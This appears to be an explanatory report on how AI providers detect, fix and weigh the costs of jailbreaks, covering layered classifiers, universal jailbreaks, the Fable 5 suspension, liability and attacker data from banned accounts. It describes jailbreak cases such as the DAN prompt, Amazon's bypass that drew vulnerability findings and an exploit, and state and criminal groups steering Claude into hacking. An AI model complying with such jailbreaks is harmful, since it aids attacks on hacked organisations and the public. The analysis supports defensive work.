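# How much effort AI providers put into finding and fixing jailbreaks in deployed language models

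## What a jailbreak is and how one is found and fixed

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write software, explain chemistry and find security holes. Some of that help could be used to cause harm, so providers use safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards, usually through an oddly worded request. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team, which Kumari cites in *Explained*, an article for Business Standard, says the consequences depend on what the safeguards were there to prevent. A jailbreak might only make a chatbot swear, or it might get real help with a nerve agent.

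No provider has blocked every jailbreak. Each has to decide how much staff time and computing to put into finding jailbreaks and how much into fixing them, and how much inconvenience to customers it will accept in doing so.

### The layers around a deployed model

Refusal training, the innermost layer of defense, teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Providers also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests, answers or both and block those they score as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its staff sort the possible uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that may be fine but are related to the danger. They then generate synthetic requests and answers for each category and train the classifier to block the harmful ones and pass the rest.

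Some harmful exchanges still get through, so providers also analyse stored traffic. Because no user is waiting, they can use a slower and better classifier, though it runs too late to stop the answer. Staff may use what it flags to ban an account or find a jailbreak that nobody has reported. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Access limits are the last layer. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from certain classifiers, and it offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of approved organisations.

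Suppose a provider has decided that its model must never give out the recipe for a certain sponge cake, and a user asks for it. Refusal training fails if the request is worded so unlike the training examples that the model treats it as ordinary baking talk. The request classifier fails if it scores the request just below the blocking threshold. The answer classifier fails if the recipe reads like any other recipe. Later analysis may flag the conversation that night, but only after the user has made the cake. A ban closes the account, but the user can open another. An access limit fails if the user is a vetted customer or has stolen a vetted customer's key.

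Anthropic calls stacking layers like this "defense in depth". If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and missed them independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. The misses are probably not fully independent, since the refusals and the classifiers both come from language models trained on similar text. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a two-stage design. A probe that needs little compute checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) in every exchange, and a larger classifier then examines the request and answer together in any exchange the probe flags. In Anthropic's tests, each of the two caught attacks that the other missed, which is some evidence that layers can complement each other.

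Because the safeguards have separate layers, people can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Within days of Fable 5's launch, a security researcher claimed to have broken its controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed the safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. These claims could both be true, because a prompt can get past refusal training on a topic the classifiers don't cover.

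### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking.

The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumed, after consulting outside experts, that a person without specialist training who wanted to build a biological or similar weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Suppose the attacker needs thirty answers, and each search for a new jailbreak carries a 5% risk that the provider notices and shuts them out. If every answer takes a separate narrow jailbreak, the attacker has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of completing all thirty searches. An attacker looking for a universal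 jailbreak searches only once, with a 95% chance of not being shut out. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the risks of using a universal jailbreak once it is found, but they show why providers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic ran a public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, in which testers had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight.

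"Universal" has no agreed threshold. That challenge set eight questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave their testers ten, and an automated grader scored how much of the harmful detail each answer contained. Anthropic's safeguards report refers to the majority of questions within a domain. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Ben Hayum uses a broader definition, counting a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A provider's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little unless the provider also gives its threshold.

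The quality of the model's answers matters as well as the jailbreak's breadth, because a jailbreak can bypass the model's safeguards but also make its answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut accuracy from 74% to as low as 32%. Others reduced it less, and Anthropic called that variability concerning.

Narrow jailbreaks can still be harmful. Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker against threats where a little guidance is enough. In hacking, for example, a single answer that reveals an unknown vulnerability in widely used software could do great damage, however narrow the technique that produced it. For this reason, Anthropic's 2026 draft scale of jailbreak severity lets staff raise a rating because of one such output.

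### The life of one jailbreak

The first person to find a jailbreak may be a hobbyist, a criminal, or a red-teamer (someone who attacks the system with permission to find its weaknesses). Finders can keep the technique for their own use, post it, sell it, or report it, perhaps through a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses). If nobody reports it, the provider may still find it in stored traffic or hear about it from the contractors that some providers pay to watch forums and black markets.

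Next, staff have to reproduce the jailbreak. They check whether the technique works, how many requests it works on, and whether the answers give an attacker anything new. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5, then only days old, to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only got through requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked on purpose. Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and four days before it published this conclusion, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

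To fix the jailbreak reported in Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. All this took about three weeks from the model's launch, and the model was offline under a government order for most of that time. Patch lag is the time between a provider learning of a jailbreak and blocking it. In 2025 Anthropic put it at 1 to 10 days for many classifier adjustments, and at weeks to months when an attack exposes a flaw in the whole design.

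A careful provider also keeps the old jailbreak and runs it against every later version of the model and its safeguards, which programmers call a regression test. This is useful because some old jailbreaks keep working. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bounty firm, tried its stock of known jailbreaks on three successive Claude models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut the testing short. The fall is large, though a raw count doesn't show how many of the 11 were serious, and 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks remaining a problem.

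A fix is rarely final. A second person may find the same weakness independently, which is called rediscovery, or may alter the old technique until it gets past the fix. Anthropic planned for jailbreaks to recur. In its 2025 report, it expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

### How a fix differs from a software patch

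Researchers at Check Point, a security firm, found a way around Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. The fault was in ordinary code around the model, and OpenAI corrected it on its own servers, as TechRadar reported in *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Programmers can often fix this kind of fault by finding and changing the faulty lines, after which the old attack fails every time, for every user.

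A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Its training examples determine the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows. Hayum explains that better data improves this boundary, but training can only approximate the one the provider wants because no model generalises perfectly. A classifier has no faulty line of code to correct, so staff fix a jailbreak by adding examples of it to the training data and retraining. This moves the boundary, and the classifier may then block harmless requests too. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, flags more benign coding and debugging work than the old one did. Anthropic's revised biology classifiers, by contrast, block far fewer benign requests than they did at launch.

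Blocking over 99% of attempts with a known jailbreak technique is different from fixing the jailbreak, since a sound patch would stop every attempt. If a classifier blocks exactly 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries a hundred variations, each with an independent 1% chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. However, real attempts aren't independent, the provider may ban the account long before the hundredth, and Anthropic says that what still gets through on Fable 5 lacks the detail an attacker would need.

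Unlike a patch, retraining can block attacks nobody has reported yet. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took six jailbreaking strategies, had a language model write a thousand imitations of each from a single observed example, and trained a classifier on the results. Attack success rates fell by 99.6% for the strategies it was trained on and by 93.6% for altered versions outside its training data. Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. False positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on advanced biology questions.

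These results are good, but they share a weakness. The test sets used attacks that were already written, whereas real attackers will study the new classifier and adjust to it.

Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It said that all software has vulnerabilities too, though these are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Providers have an interest in saying this because it excuses failures in advance, but people who test models professionally agree. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some safeguards are improving but all are still vulnerable. He said the improvement comes from effort and investment, and that more capable models don't bring it by themselves.

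### What finding costs and what fixing costs

Providers find jailbreaks partly by paying people to look for them. Anthropic's 2025 bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the company also pays its own red-teamers and the contractors who watch the black markets. Providers can also analyse stored traffic, which takes computing power and requires keeping the traffic. Some business customers dislike having their traffic kept, and Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

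In Anthropic's 2025 test, making a new classifier to fix a jailbreak took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into service could take days. The lasting burden comes from running the classifier on every customer's traffic. Anthropic's first generation raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The two-stage design of January 2026 cut the added computing cost to roughly 1%, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

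Fable 5 then introduced much broader classifiers. At launch, Anthropic said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% because it is an upper limit, counts sessions rather than requests, and includes some harmful sessions. But Anthropic also said it had set these classifiers to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch, so they probably block customers with harmless requests more often. Staff effort is harder to estimate. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams, but it didn't say how many there were or how they divided their time between finding and fixing jailbreaks.

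### From shared prompts to layered classifiers

In the first months of ChatGPT, users could jailbreak it by copying text. By 2023 they were sharing a prompt called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which they could add to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. Providers responded with more refusal training, red-teaming and bounties, but for a long time attackers kept up easily. Peng and colleagues noted in 2024 that users had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. As late as May 2025, Anthropic wrote that widely known universal jailbreaks still worked on most models without the kind of classifiers it was then introducing.

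In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of those classifiers, published in early 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In May 2025 the company deployed a version on Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. The second generation followed in January 2026, and its testers found no universal jailbreak. A month later the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack, and in April the institute broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak after six hours, according to CNAS. Fable 5 came out in June with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and within days the Amazon report led to its suspension. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a common rating system for jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability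 gains*, the system scores scope from zero, for a technique that works on one specific action or target, to three, for one that works across unrelated categories of cyberattack. The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

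## What a provider gains and loses by investing in safeguards

Safeguards take staff time and computing power, and they try customers' patience. Much of the benefit goes to people who have never paid the provider but whom an attacker would have harmed. How much a provider spends on safeguards therefore depends partly on how much that harm would also hurt the provider through lost sales, lawsuits or government action.

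### Who bears the harm

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic described the case in its S-1 of October 2026 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public), according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The hacked organisations presumably bore most of the damage, and they may not have been Anthropic's customers.

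Jailbreaks could harm many people besides the provider. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. If such an attack succeeds, the victims and their families suffer most, and the public pays for the hospitals, the police and the rebuilding. The provider's customers also suffer, though less, because a more cautious provider blocks more of their harmless requests or withdraws the model they rely on. The provider loses some sales and staff time, and perhaps a lawsuit.

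Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the provider would have borne $5 million. Society as a whole would gain $90 million from the safeguard, but the provider would lose $5 million by paying for it. A company that looks only at its own accounts won't buy it, even if nobody there is careless or malicious. (The numbers are invented.)

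Some benefits of a permissive model also go to outsiders. If a classifier stops a programmer from finding a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital stays exposed, and the provider doesn't bear that loss either. So tightening safeguards doesn't always help society. Because outsiders bear some of the harm from both jailbreaks and wrongly blocked requests, a provider has reason to spend too little on finding jailbreaks and on building classifiers that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

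The purpose of a prospectus is to tell investors what they could lose, and Anthropic's S-1 accordingly warns them that a failure to manage AI safety could hurt the company's brand and financial results. The filing devotes more than 90 pages to risks and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it covers the risks to people other than investors only thinly, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

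### Reputation, customers and promises

A provider whose model helped with a massacre would probably lose customers, staff and political support, so it has a reason to spend on safeguards even if no law requires it. However, reputation depends on the failures people hear about. A company that searches hard for jailbreaks will find more of them than one that doesn't look, and if both publish what they find, the careful company can look less safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside red-teaming, which gives them a motive to play down reported jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, and they alone decide when to update the safeguards. His organisation would benefit from more outside testing,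 but he has also seen these exchanges first-hand.

Business customers give providers reasons both to invest in safeguards and to limit them. They want a supplier that stays out of scandals. But a firm that uses a model to write software loses nothing directly when the same model helps a stranger write malware, and it notices when the provider blocks its requests or stores its data. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by the company's recent standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists the data-retention rule for Fable among the possible reasons, along with several models that people disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI. No published figure isolates the effect of the retention rule.

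Published commitments can also raise spending, because the provider needs staff to carry them out. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels through which people submit jailbreaks. It said it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as staff had confirmed their severity. It also offered the US government early access to new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. A company can usually rewrite a voluntary promise, so the promise binds it only if someone is ready to punish a breach. Anthropic made these promises at the end of a dispute in which the government had taken its newest product off the market.

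### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 2, the administration issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test case, according to multiple sources cited in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

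In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. In the final weeks, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Accounts of the US government's response differ. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while Lawfare cites an official who said that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined.

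Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

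An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

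Anthropic's technical staff then went to Washington to work on the safeguards with officials. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the company arrived hoping to prove it had already fixed the problem. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

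The retrained classifier blocks over 99% of attempts that use Amazon's technique, but it also produces more false positives in coding. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead, so a false positive usually gives Fable 5's users a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Even so, users had complained before the change that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

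### The dispute over severity

The government's most formal statement was a June 12 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary, though Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). Reuters reported that Lutnick warned of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries (iTnews). Neither account of the letter describes the jailbreak.

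On June 13, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, posted on X a fuller account of what he believed had happened, after talking to people inside and outside the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

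Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities it found were minor and already known, and the company reran the tasks and showed that weaker models could find them too. Amodei made a similar argument to officials in three phone calls on the day of the order but didn't convince them, according to Politico reporting summarised in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had only asked what any defender would ask.

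Anthropic and the administration disagree partly about what to measure. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the answers Amazon's researchers got, while the administration seems to have judged it by the abilities the safeguards were holding back. One official told Axios that other models aren't national security threats because they fall short of Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that a small model can write the same exploit, because Fable 5 could perhaps go on to do something worse and the small model couldn't.

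Accounts differ on whether the technique could have got anything worse out of Fable 5. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities, while Anthropic said it reached only routine defensive work. Anthropic's account has better support. The company named the models it tested, an outside expert who had read the report agreed with Anthropic, and none of the officials quoted in these reports gave an example of a dangerous answer. The government's best evidence is that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first fix, although that comes from one unnamed official. Anthropic says CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's own account of CAISI's opinion of its product.

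The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic refused to act. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never declined to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a company told to withdraw its main new product within 90 minutes, without a reason, might refuse but still be willing to fix it.

The White House may also have had motives other than the jailbreak. Semafor was told, according to Tom's Hardware, that it acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Sacks denied any connection with the company's earlier quarrels with the government.

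### How the suspension changed the incentives

If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depended on Fable 5, the model's 18 days offline put roughly $230 million at risk. Thezvi's third-quarter figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and 45% growth imply about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. That fits the $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The tenth is a guess, and many customers will have switched to Opus 4.8 and kept paying. But $230 million would also have paid for thousands of universal jailbreaks at the top rate of Anthropic's 2025 bounty, so even a small chance of another suspension could justify a lot of searching for them.

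The threat of suspension gives a provider a reason to spend more on finding jailbreaks only if that spending makes suspension less likely. Anthropic had doubled its staff and organised thousands of hours of testing, but it still lost its model to a suspension within four days. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no provider could release a new one. If that is right, looking for jailbreaks does little to protect a provider from suspension.

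A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. If that is right, a provider gains by answering reports quickly and keeping staff ready to retrain a classifier at short notice. It also gains by giving way to officials even when it thinks they are wrong about how serious a problem is, and the easiest way to reassure them is to block more requests. Moussouris thinks blocking more would be a mistake, because to keep up with attackers, defenders need the kind of help from AI models that would be blocked.

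David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

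The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call such a model and to review their legal and contractual duties before switching to another. This work is tedious and expensive, and a customer who has done it has a much more direct reason to ask how its supplier handles jailbreaks.

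The suspension seems to have changed Anthropic's effort on hacking jailbreaks more than on biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the company soon opened a public channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, while people who found jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons still had to join a closed programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is no smaller. This probably explains much of the difference. The risk that a published weapons jailbreak could do irreversible damage may be another reason, but Anthropic could keep the details secret and still accept reports from anyone.

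### Harmful content that is available elsewhere

Some people think providers should spend little on most jailbreaks. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, a blog article from the Belgian university KU Leuven, writes that companies don't care about jailbreaking and that he partly agrees with them. One of his reasons is that a jailbroken chatbot gives people little that they couldn't get from search engines, textbooks or online communities. Another is that serious attackers have easier options, such as downloading a capable open model whose refusals someone has already removed. Nobody can patch that model afterwards, whereas someone who relies on a jailbreak has to find a new one whenever the provider blocks it.

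A provider that fixes a jailbreak for swearing, crude insults or the chemistry in a school textbook avoids some embarrassment but probably prevents hardly any harm. How much harm a fix prevents depends on the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

The argument is weaker for weapons, because a textbook can't explain what went wrong in a novice's failed attempt, and Boko Haram reportedly wants chatbots for troubleshooting, among other things. It is weaker still for hacking, where the model can do the work itself, which no library can. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Van hamme expected his conclusion to be temporary, because more capable models would raise the stakes. He doesn't say when it would stop holding, but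 the models he had in mind were evidently much weaker than Mythos.

Anthropic used the same argument in its own defence in June 2026, when it pointed out that other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The argument was fair for those vulnerabilities. One of the models was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose earlier versions anyone can download, so blocking these answers in Fable 5 would have stopped very few attackers. But the comparison has to be repeated for each jailbreak and each new model, and it changes with time. If open models reach the level of Mythos in a year, a safeguard on Mythos-level hacking protects for about a year. Defenders can use that time to repair their software, which may matter a great deal, but the safeguard loses most of its value afterwards.

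### Whether liability discourages reports

If victims can sue a provider for the harm that follows a jailbreak, the provider has to count some of their losses as its own. But liability could also make things worse. A plaintiff who claims negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a file of ignored warnings is strong evidence of that. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this warning and conclude that a provider has a perverse incentive to leave reports of jailbreaks unanswered.

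Two pieces of evidence have been offered for the claim that AI companies ignore jailbreak reports to avoid a written record that could make them liable. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted guidance on making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company ignores reports for that reason, and an understaffed inbox would explain the automated reply just as well. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks to them, which companies trying to avoid a written record would be unlikely to do.

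The legal reasoning also has gaps. If a provider ignores an emailed report, the sender still has a copy, and the automated reply Barton-Cooper received is evidence that his message arrived. Courts in negligence cases also ask what a company should have known, and providers can hardly claim that jailbreaks surprise them. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, and many states have similar rules, so providers have less reason to fear that a repair will look like a confession.

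Once a provider receives a report of a jailbreak, liability gives it a strong reason to act. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Anthropic can often retrain a classifier against a known jailbreak within days. If a reported jailbreak helps with chemical weapons, a company that did nothing about it would fare very badly under Hand's test.

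The argument is more convincing for reports that a provider hasn't yet received. A provider deciding whether to open a reporting channel, or pay for another month of red-teaming, knows it may end up with a list of flaws it can't fix quickly. Negligence law can therefore encourage providers to fix the flaws they know about while discouraging them from looking for more. Strict liability, under which a provider pays for the harm however careful it was, would mostly remove this problem, because not knowing about a flaw would no longer be a defence.

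Any form of liability has limits as an incentive. A victim would have to prove that the model's answers contributed to the attack, which is hard if the attacker deleted the conversation or used several models. The provider would argue that the criminal was to blame. No company can pay out more than it has, either. Thezvi puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, but a pandemic can cost trillions, so in the worst cases the provider would pay for only a fraction of the harm.

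### What legislation requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The Code doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand, how quickly a provider must fix a jailbreak or how much it must spend. Each provider proposes how robust its safeguards need to be, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge the proposal.

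California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates safeguards less directly. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it uses outside parties to check that those measures work. If the developer doesn't follow its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. So a company's published promises about safeguards can become enforceable in California, although the company still decides how ambitious they are. A $1 million fine is also far smaller than the revenue that Anthropic risked in June 2026.

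SB 53 sets no standard for resistance to jailbreaks, and it would not require providers to report most of them. Misuse generally becomes a reportable incident only once it has caused catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a hacker directs a jailbroken model step by step may not count. Amazon's finding would not have been reportable because it harmed nobody.

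The Californian law also allows for the argument that harmful content is available elsewhere. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Under that wording, a provider could excuse a leak of dangerous information by pointing to a textbook, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

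In June 2026 the US government instead used export-control powers, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. In his letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but according to Anthropic he gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company couldn't tell from the letter how robust its safeguards had to be.

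## Estimating how many attackers there are and how they will behave

How robust safeguards need to be depends partly on who attacks them. If ten people would need a year to find a way through, a thousand equally skilled people would need about four days. Providers don't know how many attackers they have, but they can make a rough estimate from the accounts they ban and work out how much an error in that estimate would matter.

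### Who attacks and why

Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are probably curious. They paste in a prompt that someone else posted, see whether the model will swear, and soon lose interest. Publicity seekers try harder because they want to be first, and they usually announce what they find. Researchers who earn a salary or a bounty mostly report their findings to the provider, though some withhold them.

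Criminals want money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude to break into companies. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. States have more money than criminals and can wait longer. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

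What attackers do with a jailbreak depends largely on their aim. Someone who wants publicity will soon publish it, so the provider learns of it too, while a spy may keep it secret for as long as it works.

Real attackers don't always fit one type. One person who extorted companies also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation were undergraduates. One politically motivated French-speaking hacker used Claude against European parties, media and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic concludes that states and criminals now differ mainly in intent, because AI gives both the same abilities. That may be true of hacking, but finding a new jailbreak is a separate skill, and attackers who lack that skill can buy a jailbreak.

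### What banned accounts can tell a provider

The most detailed public data on malicious users comes from three Anthropic employees. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

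About two-thirds of the users (560) had Claude help write malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines in a network they had already broken into. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

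In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. A provider therefore can't ignore people just because they would be harmless without the model.

However, the 832 accounts are a biased sample of attackers. They include only users Anthropic caught and banned, and the people with the best jailbreaks are probably among the hardest to catch. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use the model), which mixed the attacks with the real owners' traffic. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it probably underrepresents people Anthropic banned after one or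 two requests.

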